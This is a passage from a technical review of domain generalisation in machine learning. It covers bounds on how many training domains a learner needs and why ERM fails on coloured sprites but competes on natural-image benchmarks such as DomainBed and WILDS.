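The formula cannot be right for the setting that Wang and colleagues describe, though. When $h$ = 1, every domain gives every input its correct label, so unlimited data from a single domain are enough to bring the excess error to zero, but the formula gives a positive number for any N. The proof seems to assume that each domain reveals the label of one random input, when it would reveal the labels of all $m$ inputs. The formula does hold for a different family, in which each domain consists of a single input with a single label. Unlimited data from such a domain amount to one example, and the theorem becomes a standard result about examples. The voting argument also still holds.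 If labels within each domain are free of noise, reaching an excess error of $\varepsilon$ still takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ domains in the worst case, but without the factor $m-1$.

Wang and colleagues conclude that future algorithms will also fail on benchmarks with few domains, such as Colored MNIST with its two training domains. This does not follow even if the formula is correct, because a worst-case theorem shows only that each learner has some family it finds hard, and Colored MNIST may not be such a family. The condition on N also excludes two domains, and probably 40, because the VC dimension of a neural network is usually far larger. The theorem also does not cover the sprites, because each sprite domain has its own colours and therefore its own inputs, a case that Wang and colleagues leave to future work.

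### The domain shattering dimension

A rule with a low average error can still have a high error in many domains. Dwork and colleagues give an example with two rules. One has an error of 30% in every domain, while the other has no errors in half of the domains and 50% in the rest. ERM on pooled data selects the second rule because its average error is 25%, although it is no better than guessing in half of the domains. Their learner instead chooses the rule with the lowest error on its worst training domain.

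To work out how many domains this learner needs, they adapt the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of examples that a class of rules can shatter, meaning label in every possible way. Suppose colours lie in a row by hue, and each rule cuts the row at one point, labelling colours to the right "square" and colours to the left "oval". These rules can give a single colour either label, but none can label the left one of two colours "square" and the right one "oval", so their VC dimension is 1. Colour tables with a free entry for each of K colours have VC dimension K.

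The domain shattering dimension is like the VC dimension, but with domains in place of examples and success or failure in place of labels. It depends on an acceptable error $\tau$ and a gap $\alpha$. A rule succeeds on a domain if its error there is below $\tau - \alpha$, and fails if its error is above $\tau$. A class of rules shatters a set of domains if, for every subset, some rule in the class succeeds on all domains in the subset and fails on all the others. The dimension $g$ is the size of the largest set the class shatters.

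Suppose that some rule in the class succeeds on every domain in the family, with a little room to spare. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of new domains on which their learner's error exceeds $\tau$ is at most

$$C\,\frac{g\,\log^2 N + \log(1/\delta)}{N}$$

where $C$ is an unspecified constant. The proof sorts domains by whether a rule succeeds, fails or falls in the gap between the two, and then repeats the classical argument with domains in place of examples. It covers every rule that succeeds on all the training domains, however the learner found it. It therefore also applies to ordinary ERM in cases like the sprites, where ERM fits every training domain perfectly.

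They also prove a lower bound of the same form without the factor $\log^2 N$. No learner can guarantee a share of failures much below $(g + \log(1/\delta))/N$. The bound holds for a slightly stricter error limit and a slightly enlarged family of domains. The family must be enlarged because the learner may know it in advance. If the original domains share no inputs, the learner might be able to pick a rule that suits all of them before seeing any data, even when $g$ is large.

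The number of domains needed is therefore roughly proportional to $g$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a class with $g = 10$ needs about 200 domains to fail on no more than 5% of new domains.

If the class has VC dimension $V$, then $g$ is at most a constant times $V\log(1/\alpha)$, and some classes reach this bound. So if $V$ is finite, a finite number of domains is enough for any family in which one rule works everywhere. But $g$ can also be much smaller than $V$. For example, it is at most 1 if the family contains only one domain.

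The gap between success and failure is essential here. Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025), in *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, define a similar dimension without a gap, for classifiers that may answer with several labels. They count a domain as a failure if the classifier leaves out the correct label too often for any class. This dimension is infinite for linear rules with more than one input variable, although their ordinary VC dimension is small. A domain is a whole distribution, and without a gap, two domains with tiny differences in distribution can count as a success and a failure.

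Tsibulsky and colleagues get a finite number by restricting the family to domains where the inputs for each label follow a bell curve whose shape is the same in every domain except for its overall width. With two labels and three input variables, their formula gives about 2,700 domains, times an unspecified constant, for 95% confidence of failing on at most 10% of new domains. Such formulas show how the number grows, but they are too imprecise to predict a threshold like 40.

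### Colour tables and shape rules

For the sprites, the domain shattering dimension is infinite if every domain has two colours of its own, the palette is unlimited, and the learner considers all possible colour tables. For any set of domains and any subset of it, some table has the right entries for the subset and reversed entries for the rest, so its error is 0% on the subset and 100% on the other domains. Colour tables therefore shatter any number of domains. In practice, each new domain brings two new colours whose table entries are not determined by the training data.

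Only two rules use shape alone, "corners mean square" and "corners mean oval". The first succeeds on every domain and the second on none. Together they shatter a single domain but not two, because neither rule succeeds on one domain and fails on another, so their dimension is 1. One labelled sprite is enough to choose between them.

A network can represent both the shape rules and the colour tables, and this combined set still has infinite dimension. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for ERM at any N. Yet ERM learned shape at N = 40, so its training must favour a much smaller set of rules than the network can represent.

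Given simplicity bias, that smaller set might contain the two shape rules and every colour rule that makes at most $k$ cuts in the row of hues. These colour rules have VC dimension $k+1$, so the domain shattering dimension would be finite. If the colours alternate between squares and ovals, a colour rule needs $2N-1$ cuts to fit $N$ domains. Once $2N-1$ is larger than $k$, only the correct shape rule would fit the data. If the learner switched from a colour rule to the shape rule between $N = 20$ and $N = 40$, $k$ would be at least 39 but less than 79. Nobody has measured $k$ for a real network, and a real preference for simple rules is unlikely to have such a sharp limit.

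A learner could also impose a stricter limit on purpose. *Finding Lost Domain Generalization* (2022) attributes performance on new domains to the model's complexity, and recommends stronger regularisation (penalties on complexity) for unseen domains than for familiar ones. In the example, a limit of 30 cuts would rule out the colour table at N = 20. But the usual penalties restrict every rule a network can learn, so a penalty strong enough to exclude the colour table might also exclude shape.

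If the palette is limited, a colour table can succeed given enough training domains. Suppose the family has 50 equally likely domains, each with its own two colours. The dimension of the colour tables is then 50. After 40 random draws, some of them repeats, the training data still lacks 45% of the family on average. After about 150 draws, it lacks only 5%. A colour table now works on nearly every domain the learner is likely to meet, even though it ignores shape.

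### Examples per domain

These results count domains and mostly assume plenty of data from each. Zheng studies how many examples per domain are enough. The analysis compares one classifier, trained by ERM on the pooled data, with the best classifier for each training domain. With N domains and $n$ examples in each, Zheng's bound on the average difference in their training losses is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\chi}{Nn}} + \frac{K}{n}$$

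Here $\chi$ depends on the largest possible loss and the required confidence, and $K$ depends on the VC dimension and on how clear-cut the labels are. More domains reduce the first term but not the second. With the values in one of Zheng's illustrations, keeping the bound below 0.1 takes about 1,020 examples per domain with 2 domains, 275 with 10 and 126 with 40. It never takes fewer than 50. (Zheng's simplified formula leaves out a positive term and gives numbers as low as half of these.)

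No experiments test this trade-off, and the proof has a gap. One step assumes that a single classifier fits the pooled data at least as well as separate classifiers fit their own domains. In general, the separate classifiers fit at least as well as the single one. For example, if red means "square" in one domain and "oval" in another, a separate colour rule for each domain can be perfect, but a shared colour rule must be wrong in one of them.

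The minimum of 50 examples per domain is also doubtful. If one rule is best in every domain, as shape is for the sprites, ordinary learning theory applies to the pooled data. Its bound on the average error over the training domains depends on the total number of examples, $Nn$, and doesn't require a minimum from each domain.

Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, give a more reliable account of the total. They assume that some rule has an error of at most $a$ on every training domain, and ask how many labelled examples a learner needs to find a rule with an error of at most $b$. In the worst case, up to logarithmic factors, the total is

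$$\frac{b}{(b-a)^2}\,N\left(V+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

If the rule may exceed the limit on a small share $\gamma$ of the training domains, $1/\gamma$ replaces N and the total number of examples needed no longer depends on the number of domains. With $a$ = 5%, $b$ = 10% and $V$ = 100, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the strict version needs 160,000 examples for 40 domains and 1.6 million for 400. If the rule may fail on a tenth of the domains, 40,000 examples are enough in both cases. The learner can take small batches from randomly chosen domains and skip the others.

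This reduces the number of examples needed, but not the number of domains. For the rule to work on new random domains, the number of available training domains must still grow with the domain shattering dimension. The tolerated share $\gamma$ also adds to the share of new domains on which the rule may fail.

### When the test domain is not a random draw

In their guarantees for new domains, Wang, Dwork, Tsibulsky and their colleagues all assume that the test domain comes from the same distribution as the training domains. In CdSprites-N, such a domain would have one new colour for all its squares and another for all its ovals. The actual test set assigns the training colours to the sprites at random. It could not have come from the training distribution, because colour predicts shape perfectly in every domain drawn from that distribution.

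A rule can therefore meet the theorems' guarantees and still fail the sprite test. For example, if squares are warm and ovals are cool in every domain the learner could draw, the rule "warm means square" makes no errors on those domains, but it would score 50% in a test with random colours.

In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork and colleagues also drop the assumption of random draws and allow any training domains and any test domain. The guarantee is correspondingly weaker. Let $S$ be the set of rules whose error is at most $b$ on every training domain. For any new domain $D'$, the learned rule $\hat f$ satisfies, with high probability,

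$$\text{err}_{D'}(\hat f) \le \max_{f\in S}\ \text{err}_{D'}(f) + \varepsilon$$

The learner does at most slightly worse than the worst rule that fits the training domains. For the sprites, $S$ includes the colour table, which has a 50% test error, so the guarantee is no better than guessing, whether N is 5 or 40.

The guaranteed error in the sprite test can fall only if the training domains exclude the colour table from $S$. If the learner considers all colour tables, adding many more domains with two new colours each would not exclude it. One extra domain would be enough if it contained all the earlier colours, each equally often on squares and ovals, because every colour table has an error of 50% on such a domain. If the learner considers only colour tables and the two shape rules, "corners mean square" is then the only rule left in $S$, and the guaranteed error falls to $\varepsilon$.

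## Whether the failure appears in natural data

With five training domains, ERM does no better than chance on the sprites. The natural-image collections that researchers normally use also have only three to five training domains, yet ERM does far better than chance on them, and about as well as methods designed for domain generalisation. Whether this conflicts with the sprite result depends on whether those collections contain a cue like the sprites' colours, and on how much of ERM's accuracy comes from the training domains.

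### ERM and its rivals on photographs and drawings

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a test suite with five datasets of photographs and drawings and two made from MNIST digits. They held out each domain in turn and trained on the others. For every algorithm and held-out domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings and kept the one with the highest accuracy on validation data from the training domains. They ran the study three times.

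| Dataset | Domains | Classes | ERM | IRM | Best of eight rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Photos, paintings, cartoons, sketches | 7 | 85.7% | 84.4% | 86.0% |
| VLCS | Four photo collections | 5 | 77.4% | 78.1% | 78.7% |
| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product pictures, photos | 65 | 67.5% | 66.6% | 69.0% |
| Terra Incognita | Four wildlife cameras | 10 | 47.2% | 47.9% | 49.3% |
| DomainNet | Six styles of picture | 345 | 41.2% | 35.7% | 41.8% |

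The last column makes the rivals look stronger than they are, because it reports the best rival on each dataset separately. Averaged over all five datasets, ERM scores 63.8% and the best single rival, CORAL, scores 64.1%. CORAL penalises differences between domains in the means and covariances of the network's features.

A method can beat ERM on a colour cue and still do worse than ERM on natural images, as IRM did. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings using data from the test domain, IRM scored 70.2% on Colored MNIST and ERM scored 58.5%. With settings chosen the same way, IRM averaged 63.2% across the five natural datasets and ERM averaged 65.3%.

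These comparisons do not show how much accuracy ERM loses in a new domain. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, estimated a ceiling on accuracy by training a network on data from every domain, including the test domain. All the networks started from a version of CLIP.

| | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
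|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no further training | 97.0% | 82.4% | 85.4% | 33.2% | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| ERM | 85.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% | 39.0% | 50.5% | 65.5% |
| CORAL | 83.2% | 78.5% | 73.2% | 39.6% | 50.6% | 65.0% |
| CLIPood | 96.8% | 83.4% | 88.3% | 58.5% | 63.6% | 78.1% |
| Ceiling | 97.2% | 87.9% | 86.2% | 92.4% | 70.4% | 86.8% |

ERM falls 21 points short of the ceiling on average, and 53 points short on Terra Incognita, which comes from the wildlife-camera data of Beery and colleagues. The Terra Incognita ceiling may be too high, because wildlife cameras often take several pictures in quick succession and the ceiling network may have trained on near-copies of its test images. Even so, ERM and competing methods clearly do poorly on new cameras.

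### Does ERM still keep up?

By 2025, ERM no longer matched the best methods on these datasets, and CLIPood led it by almost 13 points. CLIPood keeps the network's weights and outputs close to those of the pretrained model, and does not compare domains. Averaging the weights over training, which also needs no domain labels, scored 73.6%. CORAL, the only method in the comparison that tries to make features similar across domains, was still level with ERM.

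Results from 2026 are mixed. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), ERM scores 83.8% on PACS and IRM 81.1%. Fishr, which matches the variance of gradients across domains, scores 85.5%, and SAGM, which looks for solutions where small changes to the weights have little effect, scores 86.4%. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) describes a causal method that beats ERM on three datasets when the pretrained part of the network is frozen. When the whole network is trained and photos are the PACS test domain, the method scores 95.0% and ERM 95.1%.

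*A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports a negative result from 384 training runs. The new scaling method trailed ERM by 0.8 to 3.0 points on four DomainBed datasets, though the difference was not significant in the main statistical test.

The strongest claim for comparing domains comes from *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025), where several gradient-matching methods, including Fish, beat ERM on the harder natural datasets. Those results use test-domain data to choose the settings, which a learner without that data could not do. On medical images, *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) found that fine-tuning a pretrained model with ERM did worse than a specialised method on all six datasets. Other methods can therefore beat ERM, but those that compare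 domains do not do so reliably, and the outcome often depends on the starting network and how researchers choose the settings.

### What pretraining contributes

CLIP was more accurate before ERM training than after it on four of the five datasets. On PACS, for example, accuracy fell from 97.0% to 85.2%. ERM training therefore made the network worse at recognising objects in the new domain, and much of the remaining accuracy must have come from pretraining.

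To see where fine-tuning helps, Teterwak and colleagues split the test images by how closely CLIP matched each one to the text of its correct label before fine-tuning. They discarded the worst-matched images because many were mislabelled. ERM scored 71.1% on the well-matched images and 47.0% on the remaining poorly matched ones. The best methods scored 84.7% and 57.2%, against ceilings of 91.0% and 75.8%. They conclude that current methods mostly exploit what the network learned in pretraining.

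The same issue affects the older results, because DomainBed's networks for natural images started from weights trained on ImageNet. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, compared ordinary ERM with a version that trains only the last layer and leaves the ImageNet features untouched:

| Test data | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
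| Office-Home, average | 67.9% | 65.5% |
| PACS, photos | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| PACS, sketches | 45.9% | 77.1% |
| PACS, average | 67.3% | 85.3% |

For photos, which resemble ImageNet, the training domains added nothing to the features. For sketches they added a great deal, so pretraining does not explain all of ERM's success. When Yu and colleagues replaced the ImageNet weights with weights pretrained without labels, ERM's accuracy on Office-Home fell from 65.5% to 57.3%. They also reran ten algorithms from starting weights that carried less information about the test domains, including random weights on the larger datasets, and the algorithms' ranking changed.

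Shi and colleagues trained their sprite networks from scratch, so pretraining could account for part of the contrast with natural images. A network that can already tell a dog from a horse should be less likely to learn a shortcut. One could test this by starting the sprite networks from ImageNet weights and checking whether ERM still needs 40 domains.

### Do the benchmarks contain a harmful cue?

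A colour table works only if colour differs between the classes within a domain. In PACS, a domain is a style that all seven classes share, so pencil lines, for example, don't help distinguish a dog from a horse. This is like a sprite domain where squares and ovals are both pink, which would give the network no shortcut to learn.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz expect that in all their datasets except Colored MNIST, the domain changes how the images look but not how they relate to labels. The other datasets may still contain shortcuts, such as a background that often accompanies one class, but nobody designed these to be strong or to reverse in the test domain.

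In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) turn this into a general criticism. On many popular benchmarks, the networks that do best on familiar domains also do best on new ones, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. A harmful cue should produce the opposite pattern. In Colored MNIST, for example, a network that follows colour does better in training than one that follows the digit, but much worse in the test. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that ERM's lead is an artefact of datasets whose spurious cues do not shift harmfully.

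A positive correlation does not prove that a dataset is free of harmful cues. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that the overall average can hide coherent groups of test examples for which the correlation does not hold. A network that misses cows on beaches may still have high average accuracy if most cows in the new domain stand on grass.

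A network trained on photographs can still learn a colour shortcut when the shortcut is strong. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) describes an experiment that varied how strongly colour was linked to category for buses and trucks. When the researchers raised the strength of this link from 0.75 to 0.9, truck detection improved on similarly biased test images but fell by 21% on unbiased ones.

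### Why natural cues may do less harm

Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, offer two further explanations of ERM's success, both conjectural. One is that natural spurious cues may be harder to learn than a tint. For example, in a collection of celebrity portraits where blond hair correlates with being female, gender is a spurious cue for a network learning to recognise hair colour. Gender may be harder to recognise than blond hair, which would make the network less likely to rely on it.

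The other conjecture is that shortcuts from several domains combine into a complicated rule, which may be harder to learn than the invariant feature. Qiao and Low therefore expect more domains to help even plain ERM. This is the same idea as the growing colour table, and the sprite results support it, but Qiao and Low did not vary the number of domains in natural data. It also cannot fully explain DomainBed. Five pairs of colours are not enough to stop ERM from relying on colour in the sprites, so if three natural domains are enough, each domain's shortcut must be much more complicated or much less reliable than a pair of colours.

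Their theorem helps with the question of reliability. It concerns linear classifiers with enough inputs to memorise every training example. Let $\gamma$ be the share of examples in which the spurious cue agrees with the true label, $\eta$ the share of labels that are flipped at random, $n$ the number of examples and $C$ the average cost of memorising one. The classifier based on the spurious cue needs smaller weights overall, with high probability, if

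$$\|w_{\text{inv}}\|^2 - \|w_{\text{spu}}\|^2 \;\ge\; n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)\,C$$

The left side is the advantage of the spurious cue, measured by how much smaller the weights are when a classifier uses it. The right side is the penalty for the extra examples that classifier gets wrong. An invariant classifier has to memorise only the flipped labels, a share $\eta$ of the data. A spurious classifier has to memorise a share $(1-\gamma)(1-\eta) + \gamma\eta$, which is $(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$ more.

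With 1,000 examples and no flipped labels, a cue that agrees with the label 85% of the time needs an advantage of $150C$, while one that agrees 99% of the time needs only $10C$. As agreement approaches 100%, as in the sprites, the required advantage goes to zero, and ERM favours any cue that needs smaller weights than the invariant feature, however many examples there are. Natural cues usually have exceptions, and the theorem suggests that these push ERM towards the invariant feature. However, flipped labels weaken this effect, and the theorem does not cover deep networks.

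Qiao and Low tested the effect of flipped labels. On Colored MNIST, the accuracy of ERM fell much faster than that of IRM and V-REx (a method that penalises differences in loss between domains) as they flipped more labels. IRM and V-REx mostly lost this advantage on natural images. On one set of images of birds on land or water, with 10% of the labels flipped, accuracy on the worst group was 64.6% for ERM, 63.3% for IRM and 66.6% for V-REx. ERM did better than both on another arrangement of the same images. On four DomainBed datasets, IRM and V-REx rarely matched ERM.

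The training domains may also differ too little for the alternatives to ERM to work. In the first arrangement of the bird data, the strength of the spurious link differed by less than two percentage points between the two training domains, compared with ten in Colored MNIST. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) similarly interprets past results as showing that methods using domain or group labels do well when the spurious signal is simple and shifts strongly, and less well with the subtle, high-dimensional shifts of DomainBed.

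Networks can still rely too heavily on natural backgrounds, as they did in the bird experiments by Hermann and colleagues. The conjecture that natural cues are hard to learn probably holds for some datasets but not others, and few researchers have measured how hard these cues are to learn.

### Adding natural domains

*Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* provides the most direct evidence on the number of domains. The researchers used ERM to train a small pretrained network, ResNet-18, on one, two or three domains of PACS, Office-Home and Digits-DG, a group of four digit collections. They also tested six domains by adding three artificial mixtures. They measured the gap between the error in the test domain and the average error on the training data, and averaged the results over three runs.

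The gap usually narrowed as the number of domains rose, with two exceptions. When photos were the test domain in PACS, the results fluctuated without a clear trend. When clip art was the test domain in Office-Home, the number of domains had less effect. The researchers conjecture that the photos resemble one of the training domains, and that clip art is unlike all of them.

Pretraining is another possible reason for the PACS exception. Yu and colleagues' ImageNet network recognised the photos with 97.7% accuracy when they trained only its last layer on the other domains, so adding more domains could improve accuracy very little. ResNet-18 is smaller but probably had a similar starting point.

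The experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of domains, because three complete domains contain more images than one and the third may happen to resemble the test domain. The gap between training and test error can also narrow because the training data become harder to fit. If the test error stays at 20% while the training error rises from 0% to 2%, the gap shrinks by two points although the network is no better in the new domain. With at most three real domains, the study cannot show whether natural data have anything like the jump seen with sprites between 20 and 40 domains.

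*WILDS: A Benchmark of in-the-Wild Distribution Shifts* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) presents a benchmark with many more domains and compares ERM with CORAL, IRM and group DRO on ten datasets. ERM was best on eight. The table shows five of the ten. "Familiar" data come from the training distribution or, for the cell images, from the test domains after some of their data had been added to the training set.

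| Data | Domains in total | ERM, familiar data | ERM, new domains | Best rival, new domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue scans | 5 hospitals | 93.2 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| Cell images | 51 laboratory batches | 39.8 | 29.9 | 28.4 |
| Wildlife photos | 323 cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 |
| Program code | 8,421 code repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 |
| Molecules | 120,084 structural types | 34.4 | 27.2 | 22.4 |

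The scores use different measures, so only those in the same row are comparable. ERM did well against the other methods with thousands of domains, as expected from the sprite result, but it also did well with only five hospitals. Its lead is therefore not evidence that ERM needs many domains.

Having many training domains did not close the gap either. The training set for molecules covers more than 40,000 structural types, and ERM's score still fell by about a fifth on new ones. With more than 200 training cameras, its score fell by a third on new cameras. Shortcuts may not be the cause of these drops, because a new camera may simply show unfamiliar vegetation or light. The results also do not show how common such drops are, because Koh and colleagues deliberately chose datasets with large drops and left out others, such as driving scenes from different places, where a new domain made little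 difference.

The tissue scans resemble the coloured sprites in that hospitals stain their slides differently, and earlier work suggests that stain is the main source of variation. However, half of the patches show tumours, and if this balance holds within each hospital, a tint shared by all its slides does not reveal the label. The network's difficulty would then come from an unfamiliar colour rather than one it has learned to associate with the wrong answer. ERM's accuracy at the new hospital also had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across training runs, so the result from a single network could easily mislead.

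### When the hospital predicts the diagnosis

The domain itself can become the shortcut if some labels are more common in one domain than in another, as Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. About 34% of their X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network could correctly classify which of the two an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time.

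The AUC is the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random patient with pneumonia than to a random patient without it, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A network trained on data from two hospitals, Mount Sinai and NIH, had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those hospitals but 0.815 at a third hospital, in Indiana. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would have given an AUC of 0.861 on the first test without looking for pneumonia at all.

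This shortcut needs at least two domains. Within a single hospital, the marks that identify the hospital appear on the X-rays of sick and healthy patients alike, so they don't help predict the diagnosis. Adding a second hospital with a different rate of disease makes them predictive. In the sprites, however, one domain is enough for a perfect colour cue, and adding domains can only make the colour table longer.

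Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, measured how often adding a second hospital's data does harm. They combined four public collections of chest X-rays in pairs and trained networks to detect various conditions. In 43% of the settings, a network trained on two hospitals had lower accuracy on its worst group of patients, across both hospitals, than a network trained on only one. This happened even though the second hospital's data made the training set more like the test set. Balancing the data so that the disease was equally common at both hospitals helped in some cases but not all.

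Training on more hospitals would not necessarily solve the problem. The shortcut relies on a list of hospitals and their disease rates, which grows with each hospital added. But an X-ray often leaves some doubt about the diagnosis, so even a network that had learned all the visible signs of pneumonia could lower its training loss by also recognising the hospital. In this respect the X-rays resemble Colored MNIST more than the sprites.

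### Making domains artificially

If collecting data from 40 hospitals is impractical, researchers can vary the training images themselves. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did this for ERM in DomainBed, randomly changing the colours of the training images in all the natural datasets and converting one in ten to greyscale. They describe such augmentation as removing features, because a network learns to ignore whatever the changes make unreliable. They list it among the likely reasons for ERM's strong results, but they did not measure its separate effect. The contrast with the sprites may therefore be partly because augmentation gave DomainBed's ERM some protection against colour shortcuts.

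Converting the sprites to greyscale might not be enough, since pink and purple can become two different greys, and the network could then learn which grey goes with which label. Giving each sprite a random colour each time it is used in training would completely break the link between colour and label, even with a single original domain. This relies on knowing in advance that colour is irrelevant, which is why Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ruled out such tailored changes for their artificial datasets.

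In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate simple objects on a table using only computer-generated images. They gave the objects, table and background random, often unrealistic textures, and varied the lighting and camera position. The network could then locate real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres.

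They also varied the number of textures, and performance on real images became much worse with fewer than 1,000. That threshold is far higher than the 80 colours in the sprites at N = 40, but the two numbers measure different things, because the textures were random from the start and did not reveal where an object was. More textures probably helped mainly by making real surfaces look like one more variation, much as extra angles helped with the rotated digits.

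Tobin and colleagues also partly separated variety from the amount of data, which the sprite experiment did not do. With 1,000 textures, a network trained on 1,000 images did about as well on real images as one trained on 10,000.
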